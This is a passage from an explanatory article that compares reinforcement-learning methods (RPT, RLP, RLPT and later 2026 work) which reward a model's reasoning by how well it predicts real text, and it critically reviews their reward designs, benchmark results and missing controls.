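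People preferred chapters written from these plans to chapters from untrained models and from models trained by imitation. The preference held for almost every quality they judged and was clearest for science fiction and fantasy. This is better evidence than a lower perplexity, because people judged the writing itself and the reward was not based on their judgements.

The reasoning didn't disappear here as it did in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the predicting model was fixed, so training could raise the reward only by changing the plans. In the other experiments, the model that wrote the reasoning also learned the answers, so it could improve by learning them directly.

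The reward still favours guessing what one author did. If the detective dies in the real chapter, a plan in which she lives may score badly even if it would make a better book. An equivalent reward for a condolence note would favour a plan that predicts one person's letter, including any clichés in it.

### Naming the next token

Likelihood rewards can also work without questions and reference answers, because every position in a corpus has a next token. Dong, Dong and colleagues (June 2025) used this fact in Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The model reads part of a text, reasons about what comes next and makes a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at one of the continuation's token boundaries, and 0 otherwise.

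Two later methods changed the reward. RLP, by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, rewards thinking by how much it raises the log probability of the real next token. RLPT, from *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2025), has the model predict a whole sentence.

| | RPT | RLP | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Next token | Next token | Next sentence, or a missing one |
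| Reward | 1 for an exact match | Gain in log probability from thinking | 1 if a judge model finds the same meaning |
| Starting point | 14-billion model already trained to reason | Base models with 1.7, 12 and 14 billion parameters | Base models with 3, 4 and 8 billion, after instruction tuning |
| Main comparison | Next-token training on the same text | Next-token training with equal text or equal computation | The same model before RLPT |

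RPT's reward is hard to cheat because a program compares the prediction with existing text. But it favours always naming the most likely token, as did the points for correct guesses in the earlier example with frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3.

RLP's reward handles uncertainty better. With $c$ for the thought, $x_t$ for the real next token and $\bar p$ for a comparison model that doesn't think, it is

$$r(c)=\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

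In the undertaker's bill, the next token was 445. A model that gives it a probability of 1/900 without thinking and 0.9 after adding up the costs gets a reward of 6.7. Another sentence could end equally well with "syrup" or "medicine". If the model picks one at random while thinking and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is 0.59 when the pick is right and −1.61 when it is wrong, an average of −0.51. RPT does not penalize the same guess, because either word is right half the time.

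This difference affects which tokens are useful for training. Dong and colleagues used a small model to find positions where the next token was uncertain, so that RPT could focus on those and skip easy ones. But a token can be uncertain either because predicting it takes a calculation or because the writer had a free choice. In one of their examples, the model's candidates for the word after "we can go over some" include "examples", "steps" and "methods". Reasoning is unlikely to reveal which of these the writer preferred.

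RLP's comparison model is a slowly moving average of the model in training. A fixed comparison model would eventually become too easy to beat, while one that followed the model in training too closely would shrink the reward towards zero.

### What the three methods achieved

RPT started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Dong and colleagues trained it on solutions from a set of 4,428 competition maths problems. On the hardest tokens in 200 held-out examples, the trained model predicted the right token 23.75% of the time, compared with 20.43% for the starting model when it predicted without reasoning. When the starting model reasoned first, it was right only 1.41% of the time, so probably much of the training went into learning this unusual task.

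The trained model also did better on other tests. Its MMLU-Pro score, with reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. On 200 questions with checkable answers, it scored 56.3%, compared with 51.2% for the starting model, and it stayed ahead after both had a further round of ordinary RL. With so few questions, much of the five-point gap could be due to chance.

The comparison with next-token training is weaker evidence than it seems. Continued next-token training on the same corpus cut the score on those questions from 51.2% to 10.7%, a very poor result for any form of extra training. The model probably stopped reasoning at length because it learned to continue short written solutions. The two runs also used different amounts of computation, although they used the same text.

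For a fairer comparison, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on 170 million tokens of text and another with next-token prediction on 6 billion tokens, which they estimated took as much computation. The average score on maths and science tests was 34.2% for the original model, 38.0% after more next-token training and 43.4% after RLP. Ordinary web pages worked nearly as well as texts chosen for their reasoning, with an average of 42.1%.

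RLP's developers also ran RPT on the same small model. With equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%. This supports the argument for the logarithm, but RLP's developers tuned both methods, and RPT's developers had used it on a much larger model that could already reason.

Some of RLP's gains are probably smaller than they look. It raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 42.8% to 61.3%, using only 250 million tokens. After the versions with and without RLP received the same instruction tuning and ordinary RL, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. When the researchers sampled several answers to the science questions instead of taking the most probable one, the version without RLP scored higher, at 66.9% to 64.8%.

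Base models often fail tests because they don't give their answers in the expected form. An early copy of the Nemotron model scored 11.6% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. In the RLPT experiments, Li and colleagues tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on instructions before starting RL, and that step alone raised its MMLU score from 30.6% to 77.8%. Instruction tuning can't have taught it that much about MMLU's 57 subjects. A method that gets a base model to answer in the expected form will therefore seem to have taught it a great deal, and its lead over other methods will shrink once all the models being compared have learned to answer that way.

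RLP improved perplexity, which doesn't depend on answer format, from 5.83 to 4.48 on Wikipedia text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute the drop to useful thoughts. But RLP takes a lot of compute, since the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens to learn from a single token in each document. When thoughts were limited to 64 tokens, the model's average score fell to 11.5%, far below where it started.

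RLPT started from instruction-tuned models, so format is less of a concern. On MMLU-Pro, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 59.7% to 64.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model from 64.9% to 68.3%. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model's single-attempt score rose from 20.6% to 27.2%. Ordinary RL with checkable answers reached 27.6%, and using RLPT first raised this to 29.9%.

But Li and colleagues compared RLPT only with the model before the extra training. They didn't compare it with a copy given more next-token training on the same data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the text, which included selected maths questions with answers.

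RLPT's reward isn't purely a likelihood either, because a judge model decides whether the predicted sentence means the same as the real one, and the judge's mistakes affect the reward. Li and colleagues first required the prediction to match exactly one sentence in meaning, but this was too strict because the model often predicted several sentences' worth of text. They then accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of the text that followed. Even so, a good sentence with a different meaning from the author's earns nothing, which matters a great deal when predicting the next line of a letter but little when predicting the next step of a proof.

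### Later work in 2026

*LoopRPT* (2026) extends the idea to models that process each token repeatedly with the same layers. Its experiments use models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, so they mainly test a different design rather than a larger scale. As a control, a copy of the model was given plain next-token training with the same data and number of steps. For the smaller model, this left most scores nearly unchanged but raised one maths score from 20.6% to 29.4%. Extra training on mathematical text can evidently produce a large gain on its own, so RLPT's lack of such a comparison matters.

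Another control, which used RL with rewards for the output tokens, cut the same model's score on school maths problems from 78.2% to 4.2%. RL on a pretraining corpus therefore does not guarantee better reasoning. It can help or ruin the model, depending on the details of the reward and the training.

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) scores several tokens at once. One of its rewards compares the network's internal vectors for the generated continuation with those for the real one, so a prediction can get partial credit even if its words differ. The paper defines this objective alongside the usual next-token loss.

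### Whether RL can take over from next-token prediction

None of these methods has replaced next-token prediction. Despite its name, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) started from a model that had already been pretrained and then trained to reason. Dong and colleagues list this starting point as a limitation in their RPT paper and suggest trying an ordinary base model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mistakenly describe RPT as small-scale pretraining from scratch.

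RLP started from base models, but the earliest of these had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Chinchilla. A network with random weights would write random thoughts, which would hardly ever help it predict anything. Bansal and colleagues got RL to work after 4 billion tokens, which suggests that the starting point could be much earlier, though they used checkable maths answers as the reward.

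The amount of computation is a separate obstacle. In RPT's main experiment, the model wrote eight pieces of reasoning for each token it tried to predict. If each piece were 1,000 tokens long, covering all 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's training would mean writing about 118 quadrillion tokens. Next-token prediction handles every position in a text in one pass. A developer could use reasoning for only a small share of positions, but the rest would still need the ordinary next-token loss.

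RL on the corpus therefore looks more like a possible stage between ordinary pretraining and later training by reward. RLP has the best evidence for this role because it beat additional next-token training at equal computation. However, its lead narrowed after later training, and its largest model had only 14 billion parameters. A developer who devotes far more computation to RL would still have reason to pretrain well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models with a lower pretraining loss earn higher rewards after the same amount of RL computation, and that models pretrained on more text improve faster during RL. In its fitted curves, the best share of computation for RL grows with the total, but the best number of pretraining tokens for a given amount of pretraining computation stays close to Chinchilla's recipe.
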